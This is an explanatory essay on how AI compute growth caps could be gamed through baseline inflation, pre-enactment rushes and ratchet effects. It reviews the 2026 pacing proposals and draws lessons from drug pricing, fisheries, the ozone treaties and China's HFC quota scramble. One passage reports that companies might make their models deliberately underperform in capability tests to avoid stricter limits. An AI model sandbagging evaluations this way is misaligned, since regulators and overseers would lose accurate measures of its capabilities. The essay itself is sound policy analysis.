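# Baseline inflation, pre-enactment rushes and ratchet effects in AI growth caps

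## What an AI growth cap limits and why its baseline matters

An AI growth cap limits how much a measured quantity, such as the computing power a developer uses for training, may rise in each period. The limit is relative to a starting level, the baseline, which a regulator would normally calculate from the figures for some past months or years, the baseline window. No AI growth cap based on past use appears to be in force anywhere, but regulators in other fields have written many rules of this type, covering areas such as fish catches, ozone-destroying chemicals and carbon emissions. In the last months of 2026, AI companies, researchers and legislators published several plans for slowing AI down that could turn into a growth cap.

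The arithmetic is short. Call the baseline *B*, the permitted yearly growth *g*, and the number of years since the baseline *t*. The allowance, meaning the amount a developer may use in a given year, is then:

allowance in year *t* = *B* × (1 + *g*)^*t*

Suppose one developer starts with a baseline of 100 units of compute, a rival starts with 200, and the rule lets both grow by 50% a year. After three years, the first may use 337.5 units and the rival 675. The rival's allowance is still twice as large, and the gap has widened from 100 units to 337.5. Neither developer can change that ratio after the start as long as the formula stands, because *g* and *t* are the same for both and *B* is based on the past. A developer who expects a growth cap therefore has a reason to care what baseline its records will show while it can still influence them.

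### What a cap could measure

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. For the usual kind of language model, a rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. Because the figure covers one model, it is fairly easy to define, but it leaves out the experiments, trial runs and data preparation before the final run.

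Capabilities compute is a wider category. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, define it as computing that has any positive effect on what AI models can do, even if the same work also helps safety. It includes training better models, experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, and running models internally to support this work. It excludes serving customers, except where the company trains on what those sessions produce. It is measured in GPU-hours, each an hour's use of one specialised chip, adjusted for chip quality. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative company, capabilities research takes 64% of all computing, serving customers takes 19%, and 7% sits idle. They admit that the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. This is a problem for a baseline, because each edge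 case gives a developer some choice about its own figure.

Pretraining loss measures a result instead of an input. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. It is calculated by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, expresses the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 0.7 in natural logarithms is a perplexity of about 2, roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss at every token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats the two as equivalent in an essay quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

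Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

The choice of measure determines what a developer can still do freely. A company that finds a more efficient training method can lower its loss without using more compute, so a cap on loss would limit that gain but a cap on compute would not. Because progress lowers loss, a growth cap on loss would set a minimum. For example, a developer's loss in year *t* might not be allowed to fall below its baseline loss minus a fixed step for each year. Under such a rule, a developer would "inflate" its baseline by starting with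 the lowest loss it can reach or claim.

### Ceilings, shares and waiting periods

People use "speed limit" and "cap" loosely for several rules that work differently, and a baseline matters for only some of them.

An absolute ceiling is the same for every developer. If it is 400 units, a developer that used 100 last year and one that used 200 may both use up to 400. The ceiling can rise every year on a published schedule without depending on any developer's past use. A partial exception is a ceiling set at the size of the largest training run so far. This depends on the leader's past use, though no one else's, and the leader could raise the ceiling for the whole industry by completing a larger run before the regulator sets it.

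A cap on the share of compute limits what fraction of a developer's computing may go to some purpose. The allowance depends on how many chips the developer has now, so a developer that doubles its fleet can double the compute it uses for the restricted purpose without breaking the rule.

A waiting period requires a developer to let a certain number of days pass between steps, such as finishing a model and using it to build another. The developer can use as much compute as it likes in the meantime.

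### How developers could respond

Baseline inflation means raising the baseline, which a developer can do in two ways. It can use more compute during the baseline window, say by running experiments of little value on chips that would otherwise have stood idle, or it can report more than it used, say by labelling hours spent on customers as capabilities research. Real inflation uses electricity and chip time, and it may well produce a more capable model, which is what the cap exists to hold back. Auditing does almost nothing to stop it, because the logs are accurate. False reporting adds no capability and takes few resources, but it leaves traces that a competent auditor can find.

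A pre-enactment rush is extra activity that a developer takes on because it expects a limit to start soon. For example, a company might move a big training run from March to December because the rule begins in January. Any limit with a known start date, including a flat ceiling or a waiting period, gives developers a reason to act early, even if it has no baseline. A baseline makes the problem worse if its measurement window includes December, because the run then escapes the limit and also raises the company's later allowances.

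Developers can only start using allowances to protect later ones once the cap has started. Suppose a developer has an allowance of 150 units but useful work for only 120. Under the formula above, it loses nothing by leaving 30 units unused. If the regulator instead recalculates the allowance each year from actual use, with the same 50% growth, using 120 units this year brings an allowance of 180 next year, while using 150 brings 225. The developer then has a reason to use the extra 30 units on work of little value, because doing so raises next year's allowance by 45. This is an example of the ratchet effect, in which people change their behaviour today because today's result sets tomorrow's target or allowance. The effect comes from the updating rule, the procedure for changing allowances after the cap has begun, so it can occur even if the regulator sets the starting baseline correctly.

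### The pacing proposals of late 2026

As written, most of the proposals that companies, researchers and legislators put forward in late 2026 are not history-based growth caps, which would calculate each developer's allowance from its own earlier compute. Most therefore have no baseline to inflate. Several do take history into account at some point, though, and a fairly small drafting change would make others do so.

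Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which then do the same.

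The speed limit, as summarised in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained frontier model in its own AI research. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The length of the wait doesn't depend on how much compute a developer used before, and the rule doesn't limit compute afterwards. Research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind, so Gould and Bostock, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

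The trigger still involves a comparison with the past. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment as covering "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", then attacks the commitment as hopelessly weak. Somebody has to decide which earlier models count as the frontier. If a law used the developer's own previous best, the developer's history would determine which of its models had to wait, though not how much it could train. The proposal would move much closer to a history-based cap if the length of the wait varied with how fast the developer had recently been improving.

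Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. The delay is measured from the company's own earlier schedule, although it sets no limit on growth. If a law ever gave credit for such delays, companies would have a reason to claim they had planned to start earlier than they really had.

Pachocki's proposal is closer to a ceiling, and it applies to results rather than inputs (main passage reproduced in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the present monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Pachocki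 expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity (loss) of about 0.68 to 0.7. The limit is the same for every developer and is lifted when a safety milestone is reached, so it does not depend on a developer's past. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to work on shared measures but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

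Because companies' models are hard to compare, a common limit on perplexity could easily come to depend on each company's past performance. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Pachocki recognizes that comparison is difficult, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) includes it among the four challenges it takes from his essay. Regulators could avoid the comparison by measuring each developer only against its own earlier models, on its own scale, and letting its loss fall by a set amount each year, but this would make the common limit a growth cap with a separate baseline for every company.

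Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version in which developers train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. What kind of limit this is depends on the baseline for "lower". The rule is a ceiling if the baseline is the best model in the industry. If it is each developer's own best model, the rule is a growth cap with permitted growth of zero, and whoever trained hardest in the last month before the freeze keeps the lead.

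The permitted rate of progress can also depend on which past period the regulator treats as normal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same held-out material from the company's own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. A regulator who used the first period as the baseline would permit about a seventh as much progress per year as one who used the second, even though both rates come from the same record.

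*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The decision to block would depend on the model, so the developer's earlier compute and growth rate would make no difference here either.

Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies publish regular, audited accounts of how they use their compute, and then move compute away from capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI research done by AI leads to runaway progress, by one year. The illustrative company above would have to cut its share from 64% to 15%, a reduction of about three quarters. The cap is the same for every company, regardless of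 how it used its compute in the past.

Because the cap is a share of total compute, however, the cut shrinks in absolute terms as the company grows. The same company would be back at its old amount of capabilities compute once its total had multiplied by about 4.3, which would take a little over two years if the total doubled every year. A developer could also inflate its total by keeping chips it hardly uses, if idle chips count. It could do this in every reporting period, whereas inflating a baseline helps only during the window.

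The plan would become history-based if lawmakers replaced the flat 15% with a percentage cut from each company's own starting share. That compromise is plausible because a flat figure affects companies very unequally. The published accounts would then supply the baselines. Larsen and Dean argue that a disclosure system companies have already built and tested would make later regulation faster to write, which seems right. But a company that expects its first disclosure to become its baseline also has a reason to make the capabilities share in it look large.

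*How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of options from the AI Futures Project, already contains an updating rule. It suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The government would then adjust these minimums according to measured capabilities. The group expects companies to react, and says they might make their models deliberately underperform in tests to avoid triggering stricter minimums. This is a ratchet effect, like that of a developer who burns spare compute, except that the companies would understate their capabilities rather than exaggerate their needs to influence future limits. The group thinks auditors could probably detect the underperformance. Another of its options is a long waiting period, under which companies could use only models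 trained at least nine months earlier for AI research. That rule does not adjust to observed results.

On December 7, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. Developers would report monthly how much compute they devote to safety and to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

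A day later, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) gave a somewhat different account, in which the office could impose limits only after certain findings, such as that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The difference affects the bill's incentives, because in the first account a cap exists from the outset and the state revises it, while in the second the observed speed of AI development helps decide whether there is a cap at all. A separate bill from State Senator Jerry McNerney would temporarily pause the development of self-improving AI. The pause would not use a baseline, but developers would have plenty of room to rush work before it took effect.

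Becker's bill starts from a share cap and a waiting period, so it is not a growth cap, but it does depend on developers' past in one respect. Becker said it would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them. If the state chose those five by measuring recent progress, labs near fifth place would have a reason to look slower than they are, which is the reverse of baseline inflation. The quarterly review could make the bill depend more on past behavior. If the office based each developer's next limit on the compute use in its last three monthly reports, the bill would become a history-based cap with a new baseline every quarter, and developers would have an incentive to use up their allowances. If the office instead adjusted a single percentage for all developers in response to safety findings, a developer would gain nothing from using more compute than it needed.

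## Calculating what a higher baseline is worth

How hard a developer will work to raise its baseline depends on what it later gains from each extra unit of compute it uses in the baseline window. In the simplest case, the regulator averages each developer's use over a window of *n* years and never revises that baseline. (Revising allowances based on later use creates a different incentive.) One extra unit in any year of the window raises the average by 1/*n*. The allowance in year *t* of the cap is the baseline times *G*^*t*, where the growth factor *G* is 1 + *g* from the earlier formula, so the extra unit adds *G*^*t*/*n* to what the developer may use that year.

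Turning this into money takes three more quantities. The value of a unit of allowance, *v*, is the extra profit that permission to use one more unit in a year would bring, after the cost of chips and electricity. The discount factor, *d*, is what a dollar due in a year is worth today. The probability that the cap becomes law in this form, as the developer judges it, is *p*. For a cap that lasts *T* years:

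gain = *p* × (*v*/*n*) × [*dG* + (*dG*)^2 + ... + (*dG*)^*T*]

Discounting shrinks each later year's benefit, and growth enlarges it. If *dG* is below 1, discounting has the larger effect, and the sum in brackets never exceeds *dG*/(1 − *dG*), however long the cap lasts. If *dG* is exactly 1, every year adds the same amount, and if it is above 1, every year adds more than the one before. In both cases, the sum grows without bound as the cap's life lengthens. With *d* = 0.8, *dG* equals 1 when permitted growth is 25% a year.

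If *G* = 1.5, *d* = 0.8 and the cap lasts five years, then *dG* is 1.2, and the yearly terms are 1.2, 1.44, 1.73, 2.07 and 2.49, which add up to about 8.9. With a three-year average and *p* = 0.5, the gain is 0.5 × 8.9*v*/3, or about 1.5*v*. A developer that uses one extra unit once can therefore expect a benefit worth about one and a half units of allowance. For a more patient developer, with *d* = 0.9, the gain would be 2.2*v*. With *d* = 0.8 and a ten-year cap, it would be 5.2*v*.

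Growth of 50% a year is close to a real proposal. In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, Nardo (2023) argued that humanity should hold the growth of AI training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (about 58%) from 2020 until 2050. Nardo deliberately proposed no policy for achieving this, so there were no baselines to inflate. But if a regulator turned the target into a thirty-year cap with fixed baselines, the sum would be about 5,850 at the same discount factor. I doubt any developer would plan on that number, because it assumes *v* stays constant for three decades. Still, a cap with an early end date gives much less reason to inflate than an open-ended one.

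The gain of 1.5*v* applies to a unit used at the end of the window. A unit used two years earlier raises the average by the same amount, but the developer waits two years longer for the benefit, which cuts the gain to 0.95*v*. The incentive is therefore strongest in the window's last year.

### When an extra unit pays

Inflating the baseline pays if the gain exceeds the net cost of the extra unit, which is its full cost minus the value of its ordinary use. A training run that would otherwise lose a little money may become profitable once the developer counts the larger allowance.

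*Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) works out the general theory for fisheries and pollution. Grandfathering gives rights to existing users because they were there before the rule. In the paper's two-period model, an unregulated firm expects that a market in permits may arrive and that its free permits will depend on its present use. The firm expands until the loss on its last unit equals the product of the discount factor, the probability of the market, and the value of the extra permits that unit earns. This is the formula above with all the later years treated as one period.

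In their model, some inflation is almost always worthwhile, because a firm that maximises profit has already expanded to the point where one more unit would earn roughly what it costs. The net cost of the first extra unit is therefore close to zero, and even a small gain from a higher baseline covers it. The size of that gain determines how far the firm inflates its baseline.

Suppose a unit of compute, which could be a fixed number of Larsen and Dean's quality-adjusted GPU-hours, costs $1 million to run. Nobody trades allowances for AI compute, so *v* has no market price, but suppose it is $400,000. Running an extra unit then gains the developer about $600,000 in expected allowances, so it profits from any job worth more to it than the remaining cost of about $400,000. If each further unit is worth $20,000 less than the last, the developer stops after about 30 extra units. It loses $9.3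 million on the work and gains about $17.9 million in expected allowances.

If *v* rose above roughly two-thirds of the cost of a unit, the gain would exceed the whole cost, and the developer could profit by running chips on work of no value.

In a hypothetical example, developer A uses 100 units, B uses 60 and C uses 20 in every year of a three-year window. The cap then lets each developer increase its use by 50% a year.

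| Developer | Yearly use in the window | Allowance in year 5 | Allowance in year 5 after 30 extra units in one window year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 759 | 835 |
| B | 60 | 456 | 532 |
| C | 20 | 152 | 228 |

The 30 extra units raise any of the three baselines by 10 and the year-five allowance by 76. Over the cap's five years, they add about 198 units to the total allowance. That is 10% more for A but 50% more for C, so a small developer has the most to gain relative to its size. Adding the 30 units is also hardest for a small developer, since C would have to run two and a half times its normal compute for a year.

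### Evidence from drug prices and fishing

No one has measured this effect for AI. However, US law limits the growth of drug prices by requiring manufacturers to pay a rebate if a drug's price rises faster than inflation from a starting level. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of legislation for Congress, projected in *Additional Information About Prescription Drug Legislation* (2022) that manufacturers would launch new drugs at higher prices to offset slower price growth later.

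The same letter covers a second rule, under which the government negotiates some drug prices, with a ceiling that also depends on a drug's past price. CBO expected this rule to raise launch prices less than the first, because negotiation could not begin until a drug had been on the market for at least 7 or 11 years, depending on its type. This is consistent with the formula. At *d* = 0.8, a dollar is worth 21 cents today if it arrives in seven years and 9 cents if it arrives in eleven.

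These are projections, not observed prices, and what buyers pay may hardly change. A year later, CBO (2023) still expected higher list prices, but little or no change in prices net of rebates and discounts in the commercial market and Medicare's Part D drug benefit. If a company can raise its baseline without changing much else, it gives up little by doing so, and an AI developer that can relabel its workloads may be in a similar position.

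The fishing evidence is a simulation. Costello and Grainger used satellite data on 4,898 vessels that fished the high seas in 2018 to estimate how productive each one was. They then modelled how the owners would act if they were certain of getting fishing rights based on their past catch. By the time the market started, the fish stock was 45% lower, the catch 28% lower and profits 50% lower than with no regulation and no expectation of any.

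In AI, as in fishing, a coming limit on an activity creates an incentive to do more of it. But the percentages don't apply to AI, because much of the damage in fishing comes from vessels depleting a shared stock of fish, and training runs deplete nothing comparable.

### How the assumptions could fail

The extra unit brings a gain only if a cap passes, the cap depends on each developer's own past use, and the window includes the present year, so *p* is the chance that all three happen. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to pace AI in the near future but complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice. A developer might therefore put the three chances at 60%, 30% and 50%, which makes *p* only 9%. The gain then drops from 1.5*v* to 0.27*v*, and in the dollar example the developer adds about five units instead of thirty. A draft bill that named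 this year as the baseline would immediately raise *p*.

The cap must also bind, meaning that it stops the developer from growing as fast as it wants to. If A would only have grown by 30% a year anyway, more allowance is worth nothing to it. The leading developers seem unlikely to grow that slowly at first. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), far more than a 50% cap would permit. Averaging usage over the three window years tightens the limit further. A developer that used 1, 4 and 16 units in those years has a baseline of 7 and a first-year allowance of 10.5, about a third less than the 16 units it used in the last year.

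The later years are harder to predict. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute per frontier model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030. A five-year cap that began in 2027 would run past that date, and its last two years account for just over half of the 8.9. If the cap stopped binding after three years, the gain would be 0.73*v*.

Trading would weaken this objection. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes how companies in emissions markets sell the allowances they don't need to companies that need more. If developers could do the same, even one with no use for more compute would value the extra allowances from a higher baseline at the market price.

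Better algorithms could lower *v*, since a developer needs less compute each year to reach a given capability. Estimates of this effect vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites studies in which the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, while the *International AI Safety Report* puts the gain from algorithms at 2 to 6 times. Falling prices for AI services are a poor guide to this gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year for a fixed level of capability, but explains that these declines also reflect better hardware, pricing decisions and extra training that developers use to make models cheaper to run.

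If *v* fell to a third of its previous value every year, the gain from an extra unit would be only 0.11 times the starting *v*, and inflating the baseline would hardly be worthwhile. Each year's contribution is smaller than the last if *v* falls by more than about 17% a year.

But *v* could also rise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress both as less compute for the same capability and as more capability from the same compute. As algorithms improve, a developer content with a fixed capability needs fewer allowances, while one trying to build the best model gets more capability from each allowance. If *v* rose by 20% a year, the gain would be 2.8 times the starting *v*.

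I think the second case describes frontier developers better. They increased the compute in their largest runs about fourfold a year during a decade when algorithms were also improving quickly, which would have made little sense if efficiency had made extra compute worthless. Regulators may also respond to better algorithms. *The Closing Window* argues that compute thresholds must come down as training becomes more efficient. If a regulator cut *G* for the same reason, a higher baseline would bring fewer extra units.

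Finally, the developer may have no chips or money left for extra work. C would have to pay now for a benefit that arrives over years, so it might be unable to finance an expansion that would pay for itself. If the cap counts all compute, a developer whose chips are all busy can't really raise its baseline, however large the gain. Only part of even the idle 7% in Larsen and Dean's illustrative company is available, because it includes spares, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. If the cap counts only capabilities compute, the developer can move chips away from customers, and the net cost is the revenue it gives up.

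### Why rivalry raises the stakes

So far *v* has been the profit from more compute, regardless of how much rivals have. But some of that profit comes from being ahead of them, for example because customers prefer the best model. Without a cap, a lead in compute is temporary, since a rival can buy more chips next year. A growth cap with fixed baselines preserves the lead, so gaining a lead in the window is worth much more. In the dollar example, if this advantage added another $400,000 to *v*, the gain would rise to about $1.2 million a unit, which is more than the unit costs to run.

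Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Fixed baselines would do this for whoever was ahead when the window closed, which makes the window the last good chance to get ahead. Amodei also gives a reason other than profit to want the lead, arguing that a leading company can do more to pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices. He says, though, that Anthropic has at times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

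Rivals can respond by raising their own baselines. Suppose B runs 30 extra units in one window year, which raises its baseline from 60 to 70 and its allowance from 60% of A's to 70%. A can restore the old ratio by running 50 extra units, which raises its own baseline to about 117. Both have paid for extra compute and neither has gained on the other, but the cap lets each use a sixth more in every later year. If C can't afford to do the same, its allowance falls from 20% of A's to 17%.

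*Strategic Behaviour of Polluters During the Transition from Standard-Setting to Permits Trading*, by Sartzetakis, Laplante and Xepapadeas, models a similar contest between firms that expect free pollution permits based on past emissions. The firms raise output and emissions in the base period, and this competition reduces or even eliminates the advantage that free permits would otherwise give incumbents. If A and B matched each other's extra compute, they would likewise lose some of the value of a higher baseline, but neither could safely stop while the other continued.

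## Choosing the baseline years: the Montreal Protocol and the Kigali Amendment

A developer can inflate its baseline only if the baseline period includes time it can still influence. The ozone treaties are useful evidence here because they have repeatedly based rich countries' limits on past years and poor countries' limits on years still to come.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to limit the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone. A country's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports. The first limits covered halons, used in fire extinguishers, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. Industry replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and later with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, governments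 meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to limit HFCs too. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the Protocol, reports in its draft briefing *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) that 173 of the Protocol's 198 parties have ratified this amendment.

Both agreements reduce the use of chemicals over time, while an AI growth cap would only slow growth. But each limit in the agreements is a percentage of a country's baseline, so a country with a higher baseline is allowed to use more of a chemical in every later year until that chemical is banned.

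### The baseline formulas

The original treaty, in the text that Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1990), published, told countries to cut CFC consumption to half its 1986 level from July 1998. Developing countries got ten more years to comply and a later baseline window. The Ozone Secretariat's *Avoided CO2e* lists the baselines for every group of chemicals:

| Chemicals | Developed countries | Developing countries |
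|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | 1989 | Average of 1998–2000 |
| Methyl bromide | 1991 | Average of 1995–98 |
| HCFCs | 1989 HCFCs + 2.8% of 1989 CFCs | Average of 2009–10 |
| HFCs | Average of 2011–13 + 15% of the HCFC baseline | Group 1: average of 2020–22 + 65% of the HCFC baseline. Group 2: average of 2024–26 + 65% of the HCFC baseline |

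The developed countries' HCFC formula in the table is for consumption. Their production baseline is the average of the results from applying that formula to production and to consumption. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan add 25% of their HCFC baseline to their HFC baseline instead of 15%. Two minor groups of chemicals have no baseline because the treaty banned them outright.

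Group 1 contains most developing countries, including China. Group 2 contains ten countries with hot climates, which UNEP, the UN's environment programme, lists as India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. These countries got more time because some HFC substitutes work less well in the heat. Under the schedule in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F*, Group 1 had to freeze its HFC use at the baseline in 2024 and must cut it by 10% in 2029. Group 2 freezes in 2028 and makes its first cut in 2032. Developed countries started with a 10% cut in 2019.

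The additions for older chemicals allow for substitution, since a country that gives up HCFCs will need something in their place. They also mean that old consumption figures can affect limits for decades. METI's *2025年 HFCの製造数量、輸入割当の限度数量について*, the Japanese industry ministry's notice on HFC limits for 2025, gives the whole formula. Japan's HFC baseline includes 15% of its HCFC baseline, which includes 2.8% of its 1989 CFC consumption. About 0.4% of Japan's 1989 CFC consumption therefore still counts towards its HFC limit.

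Belize provides a worked example of the Group 1 formula. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) gives its HFC consumption as 73,601 tonnes in 2020, 1,137,903 in 2021 and 121,648 in 2022. These are tonnes of CO2 equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Belize's HCFC baseline is about 89,000 tonnes on the same scale, and 65% of that is 57,879. Its HFC baseline is therefore:

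(73,601 + 1,137,903 + 121,648) / 3 + 57,879 = 444,384 + 57,879 = 502,263 tonnes

The odd figure for 2021 is a mistake that tripled Belize's baseline. Belize has asked to replace it with 112,035 and to make small changes to the figures for the other two years, which would reduce the baseline to about 163,000 tonnes.

In the corrected version, the HCFC part makes up about 35% of the baseline, and nobody can change it by using more HFCs now. This fixed addition loosens the limit but doesn't weaken the incentive to inflate, because each extra tonne of HFCs in the window still raises the baseline by a third of a tonne.

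### Which windows were still open

Governments adopted the 1986 baseline in September 1987, too late for any country to raise its CFC use for that year. The 2011–13 window for developed countries' HFCs had also closed almost three years before the Kigali meeting. Governments chose other windows in advance. The CFC window for developing countries was more than seven years away in 1987. Governments chose the 2009–10 HCFC window in 2007, and the two HFC windows for developing countries were three and seven years away at the time of the Kigali meeting.

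Baseline years can already be past when governments agree on them and still fall in a period when people expected a limit. The negotiations that led to Kigali took seven years, and 2011–13 fell in the middle of them. A country that wanted to inflate its baseline then would have had to guess that a deal would come and which years would count. In the earlier formula, *p* was above zero but well below the level it reached for developing countries once the treaty named their years.

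The United States later used past years to set limits for individual companies. Under a law passed in 2020, the EPA, its environmental regulator, based each company's HFC allowances on its three highest years between 2011 and 2019. Those years were over before the law passed, so companies could not raise their figures in response.

### The scramble for quotas in China

HCFC use in developing countries grew before 2010, but it is impossible to tell from total figures how much of that growth was an attempt to raise HCFC baselines. These countries also had to stop using CFCs by 2010 and needed replacements. Some HCFC-22 factories had another reason to produce more: they could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a by-product.

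China's experience with HFCs is much clearer, because companies described what they were doing. The Kigali baseline applies to the whole country, so a company's direct reason to produce more comes from how the government divides the national limit. Under the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's draft plan for 2024, *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, a producer's quota for each HFC is its average verified output in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Plants that started later get no quota of their own and have to obtain one from existing producers. The ministry published the draft in 2023, but companies had already been competing for quotas for three years because they expected such a rule.

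Securities Times (2023), a Chinese financial newspaper, interviewed several of them. A saying in the industry was that every tonne produced for three years was sold at a loss. Juhua, one of the largest producers, sold 46% more HFC refrigerants to outside customers in 2020 than in 2019, at prices 32% lower. Its annual profit fell from 899 million yuan to 95 million. Profits at two rivals, Sanmei and Yonghe, fell by 66% and 27%. A Juhua representative said the company had sacrificed profit during the contest and would end up with the most quota whatever the final rules were.

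The companies also had far more capacity than they used. By September 2022, Chinese factories could make 502,000 tonnes a year of HFC-32, the main refrigerant in home air conditioners, but they made only 244,000 tonnes in 2021. The newspaper put capacity use across the three main HFCs at about 45%. Tang, Zhang and Xing (2024) say in *制冷剂*, a brokerage report on refrigerants, that companies expanded capacity from 2018 to 2022 to win larger quotas.

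At the time of the interviews, HFC-32 cost about 18,000 yuan a tonne to make and sold for 12,000 to 14,000, a loss of roughly 5,000 yuan per tonne. We can use the formula from the previous section to estimate when it would be worth taking that loss to gain quota. Each extra tonne made in 2022 brought a third of a tonne of quota in every year from 2024. If we count only the five years to 2028 and use a discount factor of 0.8, the company would recover its 5,000 yuan if each tonne of quota later earned a profit of about 7,000 yuan. With a discount factor of 0.9, the profit would need to be about 4,500 yuan.

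Prices recovered, and by February 2024 HFC-32 sold for 21,000 to 25,000 yuan a tonne, according to the brokerage note *含氟制冷剂行业点评* (Yang and Zhang, 2024). If production still cost 18,000, the profit was 3,000 to 7,000 yuan a tonne, close to what a company needed. Prices then rose steadily through 2024 and 2025, according to CHEAA, China's household appliance association, and quotas will remain valuable after 2028. Selling at a loss was probably a good investment, at least for companies that could afford three bad years.

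### Separating inflation from demand and the pandemic

Chinese HFC use would have grown even without quotas. Peking University (2019) reported that consumption was already rising by 20% a year before the window opened. Worldwide, HFC use was growing by 10% to 15% a year in 2016, mostly because HFCs were replacing older chemicals and more people were buying cooling appliances.

Prices help distinguish the two causes. If customers want more of a product, sales and prices normally rise together. At Juhua, sales rose steeply while prices fell by a third, and the industry later sold HFC-32 below cost. This looks like companies pushing out supply. The pandemic could also have lowered prices, and Juhua's representative said the pandemic had held back normal demand for three years. But weak demand alone would have reduced sales, and it would not explain why companies kept making products at a loss.

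The timing also suggests that producers inflated their baselines. Yonghe stopped making HFC-32 around the end of the window, when its managers judged that past output would earn the company about enough quota. Someone at Sanmei asked why the company should sell at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer affected quotas. HFC production and consumption in developing countries peaked in 2022, the last year of the Group 1 window, and fell in 2023, a year before the freeze. The Ozone Secretariat's anniversary briefing calls this early decline a significant achievement. Part of the decline may be, but an end to baseline inflation would produce the same pattern, and China accounts for about 98% of Group 1's production baseline.

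China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment came to the same view of the companies' motives, writing in its explanatory note to the draft plan that producers had kept supplies plentiful in the baseline years to raise their quotas. The note also gives an example of ordinary growth. Use of HFC-23 for etching computer chips rose from 1,180 tonnes in 2020 to 2,000 in 2022, which the ministry attributed to the expanding semiconductor industry. The ministry let producers apply for HFC-23 quotas based on need rather than past output.

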